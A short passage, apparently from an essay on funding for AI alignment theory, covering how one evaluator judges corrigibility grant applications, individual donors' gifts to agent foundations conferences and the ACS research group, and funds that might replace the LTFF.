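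If judgment is what the field lacks, lone theorists look more valuable, because much of conceptual research is noticing what everyone else has missed. They still have to persuade an evaluator that they have done so. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes how one evaluator assesses proposals for research on AI systems that let people correct them. The evaluator cares less about the project than about whether $25,000 could lead someone to work on alignment for the rest of their career, and expects many applicants to lie. An applicant's history therefore counts for a lot, as it did at the LTFF.

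Individual donors often choose in the same way. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) lists $20,000 to help Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel run agent foundations conferences and $50,000 for the research group ACS. The donor chose ACS largely out of respect for the thinking of Jan Kulveit, who works there. More donors like this would help theorists who already have readers, but newcomers would still need somewhere to apply without an introduction. For now, the Transformative AI Fund and Lightcone Commons are the closest replacements for the LTFF.
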